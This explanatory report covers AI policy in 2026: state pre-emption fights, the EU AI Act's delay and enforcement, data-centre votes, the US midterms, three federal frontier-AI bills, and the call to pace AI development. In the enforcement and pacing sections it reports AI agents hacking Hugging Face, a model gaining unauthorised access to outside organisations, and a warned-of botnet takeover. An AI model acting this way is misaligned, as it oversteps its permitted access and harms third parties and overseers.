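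But relying on states has problems too. California earns a great deal from AI companies and may hesitate to antagonize them, and in both California and New York the governor insisted on a milder law than the legislature first passed. A state also has little power over a model that a foreign company trains abroad and publishes online.

### Where pre-emption stands

By the end of November 2026, none of the attempts to override state AI laws had become a statute. Members of Congress have moved towards a compromise in which the federal government would regulate frontier developers and the states would give up some of their powers in return.

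Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the first version in June. It included requirements on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In exchange, it would have limited state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The head of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers only in the areas the bill covered, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section*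 from Trahan's office (2026).

Trahan's revision of 19 November goes much further towards the states' position by making the federal rules a floor, so states could keep stricter rules of their own. If Congress gave developers seven days to report a serious incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, and only California's slower 15-day deadline would be overridden. If the federal rules were a ceiling instead, New York would have to give up its deadline.

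Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which improves the chances of a federal floor, but any bill also needs the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Somebody would also have to decide which state laws are more protective, which won't always be obvious. For example, New York requires faster incident reports than California, but California protects some whistleblowers whom New York's amended law does not.

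## The European Union's AI Act and its delay

The European Union passed a binding AI law while the United States was still arguing about whether to have one. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was due to apply in stages over the next three years. In July 2026, the EU postponed most of the Act's rules on high-risk uses, six days before they were due to apply. Those rules mainly concern ordinary products, such as software that sorts job applications. The EU did not change the dates for frontier developers' duties.

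### How the Act works

The Act bans a few uses of AI outright. They include systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways or score them unfairly, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). (The Commission is the EU's executive, which proposes laws and enforces some of them.)

The Act allows high-risk uses under certain conditions. Some high-risk systems stand alone, such as software for choosing job applicants, judging who gets a loan or recognising faces. Others are parts of products already covered by safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must manage the risks, document how the system works, and show that it is accurate and that people can oversee it.

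The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply however customers use the models. Every developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

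These extra duties matter more for AGI than the rest of the Act. An AGI model would almost certainly pass the threshold, and its developer would have to deal with those dangers even if no customer used the model for a high-risk purpose. The high-risk rules would matter too if, say, an employer used the model to choose staff. But the Act doesn't require a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

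### How the delay came about

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, published an open letter asking the European Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. They wanted to pause the rules for both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply that August as planned. In November, however, the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

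The economic argument for this was older than the letter. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, mentions two reports on Europe's economy by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. After these reports, EU leaders called in November 2024 for a "simplification revolution" in business regulation. The argument is strongest for small companies, because much of the cost of documenting a high-risk system is the same however many customers buy it. It is weaker when applied to foreign competition, since an American company selling the same system in Europe has to follow the same rules. Still, rules that slow AI adoption in European hospitals and factories could hurt the economy wherever the software comes from.

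In *EU*, Reuters' Mukherjee and Meijer (2025) described the proposal as partly an attempt to head off criticism from Big Tech. Researchers at AlgoSoc, a Dutch programme on algorithms and society, partly attribute the Commission's wider change of direction to "relentless pressure" from the Trump administration and a handful of technology companies.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the delay, officially attributes it to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes the same problems. The Act sets out what a high-risk system must achieve but leaves much of the technical detail to European standards bodies, and a company that follows their standards is presumed to comply. Without the standards, a manufacturer would have had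 to guess what a regulator would accept.

Late standards explain the pattern of the delay better than pressure from Washington does. Most of the frontier developers with duties under the Act are American, and the EU did not delay those duties. But late standards don't explain the whole package, which also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope and narrowed the definition of a safety component. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology trade association, had named machinery manufacturers among the companies struggling with the high-risk rules. It wanted a quick delay first and deeper changes afterwards.

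### What the EU adopted in 2026

When the Commission made its proposal, Euronews (2025) reported a warning that members of the European Parliament might be reluctant to change laws they had recently passed. The high-risk rules would apply in August 2026 unless lawmakers agreed on a delay. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the final text on 16 June, the Council followed on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July.

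| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people when they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for existing ones |
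| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

So the companies behind the open letter got 16 months instead of two years for stand-alone systems, a year for products, and nothing for general-purpose models. (The original Act already gave developers of models on sale before August 2025 extra time, generally until August 2027, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026).)

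The delay will have effects after December 2027, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. AI products change often, so many may lose the exemption fairly soon, but companies now have a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterward.

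The 2026 law also tightened the Act in places. It banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban includes general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards against such output. The law strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. With some exceptions, the office alone now supervises AI products made by the same corporate group as their underlying model, such as ChatGPT. It can inspect these companies' premises and impose daily penalties for defying its orders.

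### Did Europeans want the delay?

A survey by Eurobarometer, the EU's official opinion poll, suggests that most Europeans favour strict AI rules. According to HTN, a British health technology site, the interviews took place in February and March 2026, while legislators were still considering the delay. The European Commission's *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026) reports that 80% thought AI development should be carefully regulated for safety, even if developers faced some constraints. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) reports that 15% instead chose as few restrictions as possible, "even if this means some safety risks".

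Both options include a drawback, which makes the question fairer than many American ones, though the drawback of regulation is again one that affects developers. The question didn't mention the Act or its timetable, and someone could want careful regulation and still think companies should get the standards before they have to comply. In the same survey, 74% wanted the EU to support European companies in developing European-owned AI, a result that supporters of the delay could cite.

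Many Europeans may not have strong views. Social Europe describes a survey of nine countries in which people wanted rules for AI, not bans. But between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment found that the EU's approach comes closest to what the public prefers, but the experiment, like the survey, was about regulation in general.

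Civil society groups opposed the changes. *AI Omnibus deal*, from the digital rights network EDRi, argued that the Commission should have supported the law with guidance, money and timely standards, but had instead used "simplification" to deregulate. It also warned of a dangerous precedent, because powerful companies could treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. On 17 June, a coalition that included EDRi and Greenpeace International protested outside the Commission with the slogan "Fight for Us, Not for Trump's Billionaires!"

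The Commission replies that later dates make the rules workable. A spokesperson told The Brussels Times that the changes set a clear timeline for high-risk systems and strengthened protection through the new bans. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) says that businesses will find the Act easier to follow while society keeps its benefits. This is a reasonable defence of delaying the rules until the standards are ready. EDRi's objection is stronger against the permanent changes, and against officials who cite late standards when part of their job was to get them finished on time.

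There is little sign that voters caused the delay, such as falling support in repeated polls or politicians campaigning against the Act. The postponed rules had never applied, so nobody had lost a product or waited longer for a service because of them, unlike the ChatGPT users whose conversations OpenAI rerouted. The recorded demands for delay came from companies, and officials cited compliance costs and late preparations. By contrast, European governments resisted pressure from industry and the US government over GM crops for years, while shoppers were wary of the food.

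With the delay, officeholders loosened a limit that companies disliked, while the public appeared to favour regulation or had no firm opinion. That doesn't make the delay undemocratic, since elected members of Parliament voted for it and voters may well care more about jobs than about when hiring software is regulated.

### The code of practice and products held back

Developers of general-purpose models can show how they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Tech Policy Press lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. The Commission can judge signatories against what they promised, but signing doesn't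 prove that they comply. Musk's partial signature suggests that his company objected more to other parts of the code than to the safety duties, which matter most for AGI.

Products that companies kept from Europe because of the Act are harder to find. Apple delayed a set of AI features there in 2024, but it blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta withheld some models that year, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, after a dispute over using Europeans' personal data for training. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't apply until a year later, so neither case is good evidence of what European users lost because of those duties.

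In 2026 European officials complained that they could not get access to a model its developer considered dangerous. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to the model, Claude Mythos, and declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model. A Commission spokesman said that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers, it would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

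### Enforcement since August 2026

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could only engage informally with developers before 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to compel them, with powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, while the largest fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million.

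The office has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office also faced a difficult case almost immediately. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face during a test, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

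The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for the developers to get their models under control. He added that the Commission could withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

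Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the hacking cases the first test of the Act's enforcement. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

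Lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays inside a laboratory, but much less for one that breaks into another company's computers. The exemption could be a serious gap for AGI, since a developer may use its most capable model internally long before release. California's SB 53 is weaker in most respects but covers internal use.

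The pressure on the Commission now comes from people who want more enforcement. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also cites a New York Times report that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not yet decided whether to regulate more strictly. They were weighing the economic and geopolitical downsides of acting if other countries didn't follow.

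*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that several research and advocacy groups asked EU leaders in November for full enforcement of the Act. They pointed out that its most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. By then, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

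## Data centres and the 2026 US midterm elections

Voters seem to have had little to do with the delay of Europe's AI Act, but on 3 November 2026 people in ten US states voted on local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Almost everywhere, they voted for restrictions. Democrats won both houses of Congress the same day, after a campaign in which political groups focused on AI had spent more than $70 million. The local votes clearly show that people don't want data centres near them, but it is much harder to tell how AI affected the national result.

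### What residents object to

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of February and March 2026, 49% of American adults opposed a new data centre in their area and 21% supported one. Opposition had risen to 61% when the centre asked again later in the year (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*). In a YouGov (2026) poll from around the end of May, 60% were opposed and 24% in favour. Majorities of Democrats (64%), independents (63%) and Republicans (52%) were opposed.

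The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to data centres rose by 12 points while Americans' broader views of AI stayed stable. If growing fear of AI had turned people against data centres, their views of AI should have changed too, so the reasons are probably more local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years.

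Some people complain about data centres because they can raise household electricity bills. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and the local utility may have to build power stations and lines to supply it. Depending on how regulators set prices, households can end up paying part of the cost.

Tax breaks for data centres also annoy people. Texas exempts data centres from its sales tax, and *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Good Jobs First that the exemption will cost nearly $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed the same politicians closing schools for lack of money and "giving billions to data centers".

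Few of these objections concern AGI safety, and a data centre that only streamed films would prompt most of them. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, however, support for banning local data centres fell when the alternative included safety rules for AI. Some people may therefore support a ban because it is the only restriction on AI that their town can impose.

### Permits, moratoriums and ballot measures

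In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a proposed data-centre campus that residents feared would use too much water and power. Annexation would have given the site city water. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, responded by switching to a cooling system that needed far less water, and went ahead with the project outside the city limits. In December, state regulators approved a contract to supply it with up to 286 megawatts of electricity.

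St. Charles, Missouri, went further that August and banned new data centres for a year. Residents had objected to a 440-acre project near the wells that supply the city's drinking water, and the developer had already withdrawn it. States have since begun to act too, which makes it harder for developers to avoid a local ban by building in a nearby town. New York and Texas had both paused permits for large data centres by the time the Annenberg Public Policy Center published its second survey.

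CNBC counted 41 ballot measures on data centres in ten states (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026), and the industry won only one (Teale, *Voters reject data centers in local ballot initiatives*, 2026). Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, which Gearino calls the centre of the movement against data centres (*How Data Center Opponents Won the Election*, 2026). Meta is building one of its largest AI campuses in New Albany, Ohio.

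The exception was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota where Applied Digital had started building a campus in 2025 with a planned capacity of 280 megawatts. Perhaps people judge a data centre differently once construction has started, but one town is weak evidence.

Data Center Watch, run by the AI security firm 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of data centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025 ($18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed), and another $98 billion in the following three months. Heatmap Pro, a research service that tracks energy projects, counted at least 25 data centre projects cancelled because of local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024. Those 25 projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

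These counts probably overstate the effect on AI, because a delayed project may still open, a cancelled one may reappear in another county, and developers often propose more sites than they intend to use. But the counts also predate the elections. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the morning after the vote, Goldman Sachs warned investors of short-term moratoriums "potentially affecting about 45% of planned US data center capacity expansion".

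Suppose a loss on that scale permanently left developers with 55% of the computing power they would otherwise have had. If their computing power would have tripled every year without the loss, they would reach any given amount about six and a half months late. The growth rate is an assumption, and this loss is harsher than the one Goldman described, which was temporary and applied only to planned expansion. Even very successful local opposition would therefore probably delay frontier AI by months, unless it spread to most of the places where developers could build.

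The delay would also be an indiscriminate safety limit, because a developer that runs short of computing power decides for itself whether to cut back on training its next model, on safety tests or on serving customers. Developers can build abroad, where American regulators have less say. Elon Musk, whose company is among those short of sites, responded to the results by saying that data centres in space looked "pretty appealing right now".

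### What the AI groups spent

Much of the money in American campaigns comes from super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) totals the spending by super PACs focused on AI, using federal records as of 6 November. Those close to the industry's position spent $27.9 million, and those wanting stricter rules spent $44.4 million.

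| Network | Who is behind it | Candidates in the general election | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman | Backed three Republicans in competitive races, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina | All three lost; its winners were mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Backed candidates in both parties | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
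| Tomorrow Together | Democratic campaigners, including a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign | Opposed six Republicans | All six lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and two unions of teachers and academics | Opposed four Republicans and one Democrat | All five lost |

Leading the Future argues that regulation entrenches big companies and helps China, and it wants one federal law to override state laws. Public First wants binding rules for frontier developers and tries to win over both parties. The other two groups are more concerned with who controls AI than with the technology, and they set out to make accepting the industry's money a political liability.

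The industry was split, with a leading developer, Anthropic, paying for much of the safety side. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* reported that Anthropic's first donation to Public First was $20 million, and Gage puts the eventual total at $40 million. Anthropic says it wants strong rules because the technology is dangerous, but it could also afford to comply with them more easily than a new competitor. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave Leading the Future $75 million between them, but the network ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent.

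The most expensive defeat was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future spent $3.2 million on Senate candidate Darline Graham, according to federal records, or $4.8 million, according to press reports. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. Hashim considers this the only competitive race the network entered, while Gage counts three.

The safety groups' record looks better than it is. The two groups that opposed candidates claim 11 defeats between them, but only ten people lost, because both groups targeted Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans in an excellent year for Democrats. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, so his is the only defeat the national swing can't explain.

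Public First offers a better test, because it gave the same kind of help to both parties. All four Democrats whom Gage names won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and is now going to Congress. Four of the five Republicans lost. If support for AI safety had been worth many votes, those Republicans should have done better. In Florida's 25th district, the two big networks backed opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's candidate, a Democrat, won.

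The spending may still influence Congress, whatever its effect on voters. Hashim expects members to be less afraid of the industry's money now that it has failed so publicly. A politician deciding how to vote on an AI bill will probably remember Graham's defeat, and is less likely to consider how much of it was due to a bad year for Republicans.

### Did AI decide votes?

WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counted 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races still undecided. Democrats also won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932 (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). Nobody attributes these results to AI alone.

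Commentators disagree about how much AI affected the results. Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter Transformer, wrote the morning after the election that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies on dealing with government, called AI "a newly prominent issue" and noted that candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

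The first two claims are compatible, since candidates can talk about an issue constantly without it changing how anyone votes. The third needs evidence that the issue changed votes. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. This may not mean the issue changed their votes, because someone who was always going to vote for the Democrat can truthfully call data centres a major factor. The question also combined AI with data centres, so a voter who cared only about her electricity bill would have given the same answer as one who feared superintelligence.

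In the September poll, by contrast, AI came last among 13 issues. The two results are compatible, because a voter can call any number of issues "major" but can rank only one first. Together, they suggest that most voters care about AI but few consider it the most important issue.

Texas shows how hard it is to isolate AI's effect. James Talarico won a Senate seat there after calling for an end to data centres' tax exemption. Gina Hinojosa, who had demanded a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, won the governorship. Ruddock reports that Democrats down the ballot campaigned on data centres. They may have won because of it, or because of a swing that also reached states where the issue was less prominent. Comparing towns that had data-centre disputes with similar towns that didn't would help settle this, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

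Whatever moved the voters, candidates now have to take a position on AI and data centres, as Hendrix observed in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (2026). The new majorities can also issue subpoenas from January. On election night, the congressman in line to chair the House oversight committee published a two-word statement, "Lawyer up", according to Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026). WilmerHale expects Congress to ask frontier developers how they test models before release and monitor them afterwards.

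The same firm advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that these match what they tell regulators. This is sound legal advice, but it may unfortunately reduce what outsiders learn about frontier AI. Much of what they know comes from promises and reports that developers were free not to publish, and closer scrutiny gives developers' lawyers a reason to advise publishing less. Binding disclosure rules would remove developers' choice over whether to publish.

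### Three bills before Congress

Congress had been slow to write such rules. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That week a coalition of advocacy groups sent Senate leaders a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), with three minimum demands: that the government set binding safety standards, that independent auditors examine models, and that states keep the right to go further.

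*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that existed by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
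| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Rule for releasing a model | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval required first | Model must meet government standards |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three and began as a bipartisan bill. The July version would have set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hasn't signed on to Trahan's revision, which lets states keep stricter rules. The bill may have lost its Republican support by winning over those who defend states'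 power to regulate.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. He had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that every AI developer should be legally required to have independent monitors inside the company. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In his June executive order, the president expressly declined to authorise compulsory licensing, but by December a White House body called the SI Force was giving frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

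The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally, as well as before release, which would close a gap in laws that apply only once a product goes on sale. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capability and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. These powers would give legal force to pacing, the idea at the centre of the September debate about slowing AI down.

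The draft's sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Maloy, who represents Utah, stressed that her state could still set safeguards.

All three bills will probably have to wait for the new Congress. The old one had to agree on government funding by 11 December and had little floor time for anything else, according to WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026). Bills that haven't passed when the old Congress ends on 3 January expire, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

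In the new Senate, most bills will still need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so 55 Democrats would need five Republican votes. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, which would require at least 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives even if every Democrat voted in favour. Realistically, a strong law needs President Trump's signature. Hashim thinks the defeat has made his signature more likely, because Trump hates losing and may blame the advisers who steered him, and because AI companies will tone down their opposition to suit a Democratic Congress. He admits that nothing is certain with Trump.

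The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary order emergency halts almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Trump signed it in March 2027, those measures would not apply until September 2028, two months before the next presidential election.

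## The 2026 call to slow AI development

Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supported it, but President Trump rejected it. By early December no law or treaty limited how fast anyone could develop AI. Anthropic had delayed one training run by at least six weeks, but Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all released new models.

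### The July statement and a resignation

In June, Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI development, loosely modelled on agreements over intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It warned that AI might soon do most of the work of building its own successors. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into its systems, and its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. Code output is an imperfect measure of research progress, because a company can ship eight times as much code without learning eight times as much about AI.

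On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development before they were needed, because the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace it. They didn't ask any company to slow down. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, had called the ability to slow development "capability restraint" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026).

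The statement came shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. The company had pledged to pause development if a model reached the "critical" level of risk in its safety policy. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the incident might have met that threshold, but OpenAI had not confirmed it. The company deactivated the unreleased model involved and restricted its researchers' access to it.

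In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. These were personal judgements, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate that risk. But they came from people with inside knowledge of the work, and public attention to the danger rose sharply.

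### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI now does more of the work of building the next generation. The other is the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents attacked targets that they had not been asked to attack. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that a group of agents with the same motives and greater abilities could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

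His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of checking that everyone complies.

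Amodei still thinks the calls for a pause as early as 2023 made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in instructive ways, and he believes that even an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

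This argument is convincing about laboratory research, but a slowdown in 2023 could have given people time for other work. Inspection methods, treaties and regulators, which the July statement said the world was missing, take years to set up, and people can start on them without a dangerous model.

Pacing would also delay medical advances. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so by his own forecast some people would die waiting. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then result in 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the world's population. By this rough calculation, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. For someone who shares Hubinger's estimate, it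 would need to remove only a twenty-fifth of the risk. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched should reject the delay.

### Who agreed and who refused

Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also wanted a compact between Washington and Beijing (Gonzalez, 2026, *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

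Altman called for only a mild slowdown. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough) have significant costs. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept this promise, because they can't see how fast it could have moved otherwise.

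Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed a coordinated slowdown. According to ABC News, some technology leaders bristled at the idea that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed the risks as overblown. He has a financial interest in the question because a slowdown might reduce Nvidia's chip sales, but that doesn't make him wrong.

On 13 September, Trump rejected the call to slow AI development. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, adding that America led China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He allowed that guardrails were possible, but said that "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen. The next day he called the concerns a hoax. Part of the industry also opposed slowing down, but the public leaned toward it in that month's AP-NORC and CBS News polls.

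Trump and his former AI adviser, David Sacks, gave conflicting reasons for distrusting the executives. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thought regulation would protect them by holding back newer rivals. He told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also said they could face enormous legal liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, so caution might serve their interests.

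Other critics doubted Amodei's motives or methods without opposing restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. He also objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks heed their supervisors because the government can punish banks, but no such power backs evaluators whom a developer invites in.

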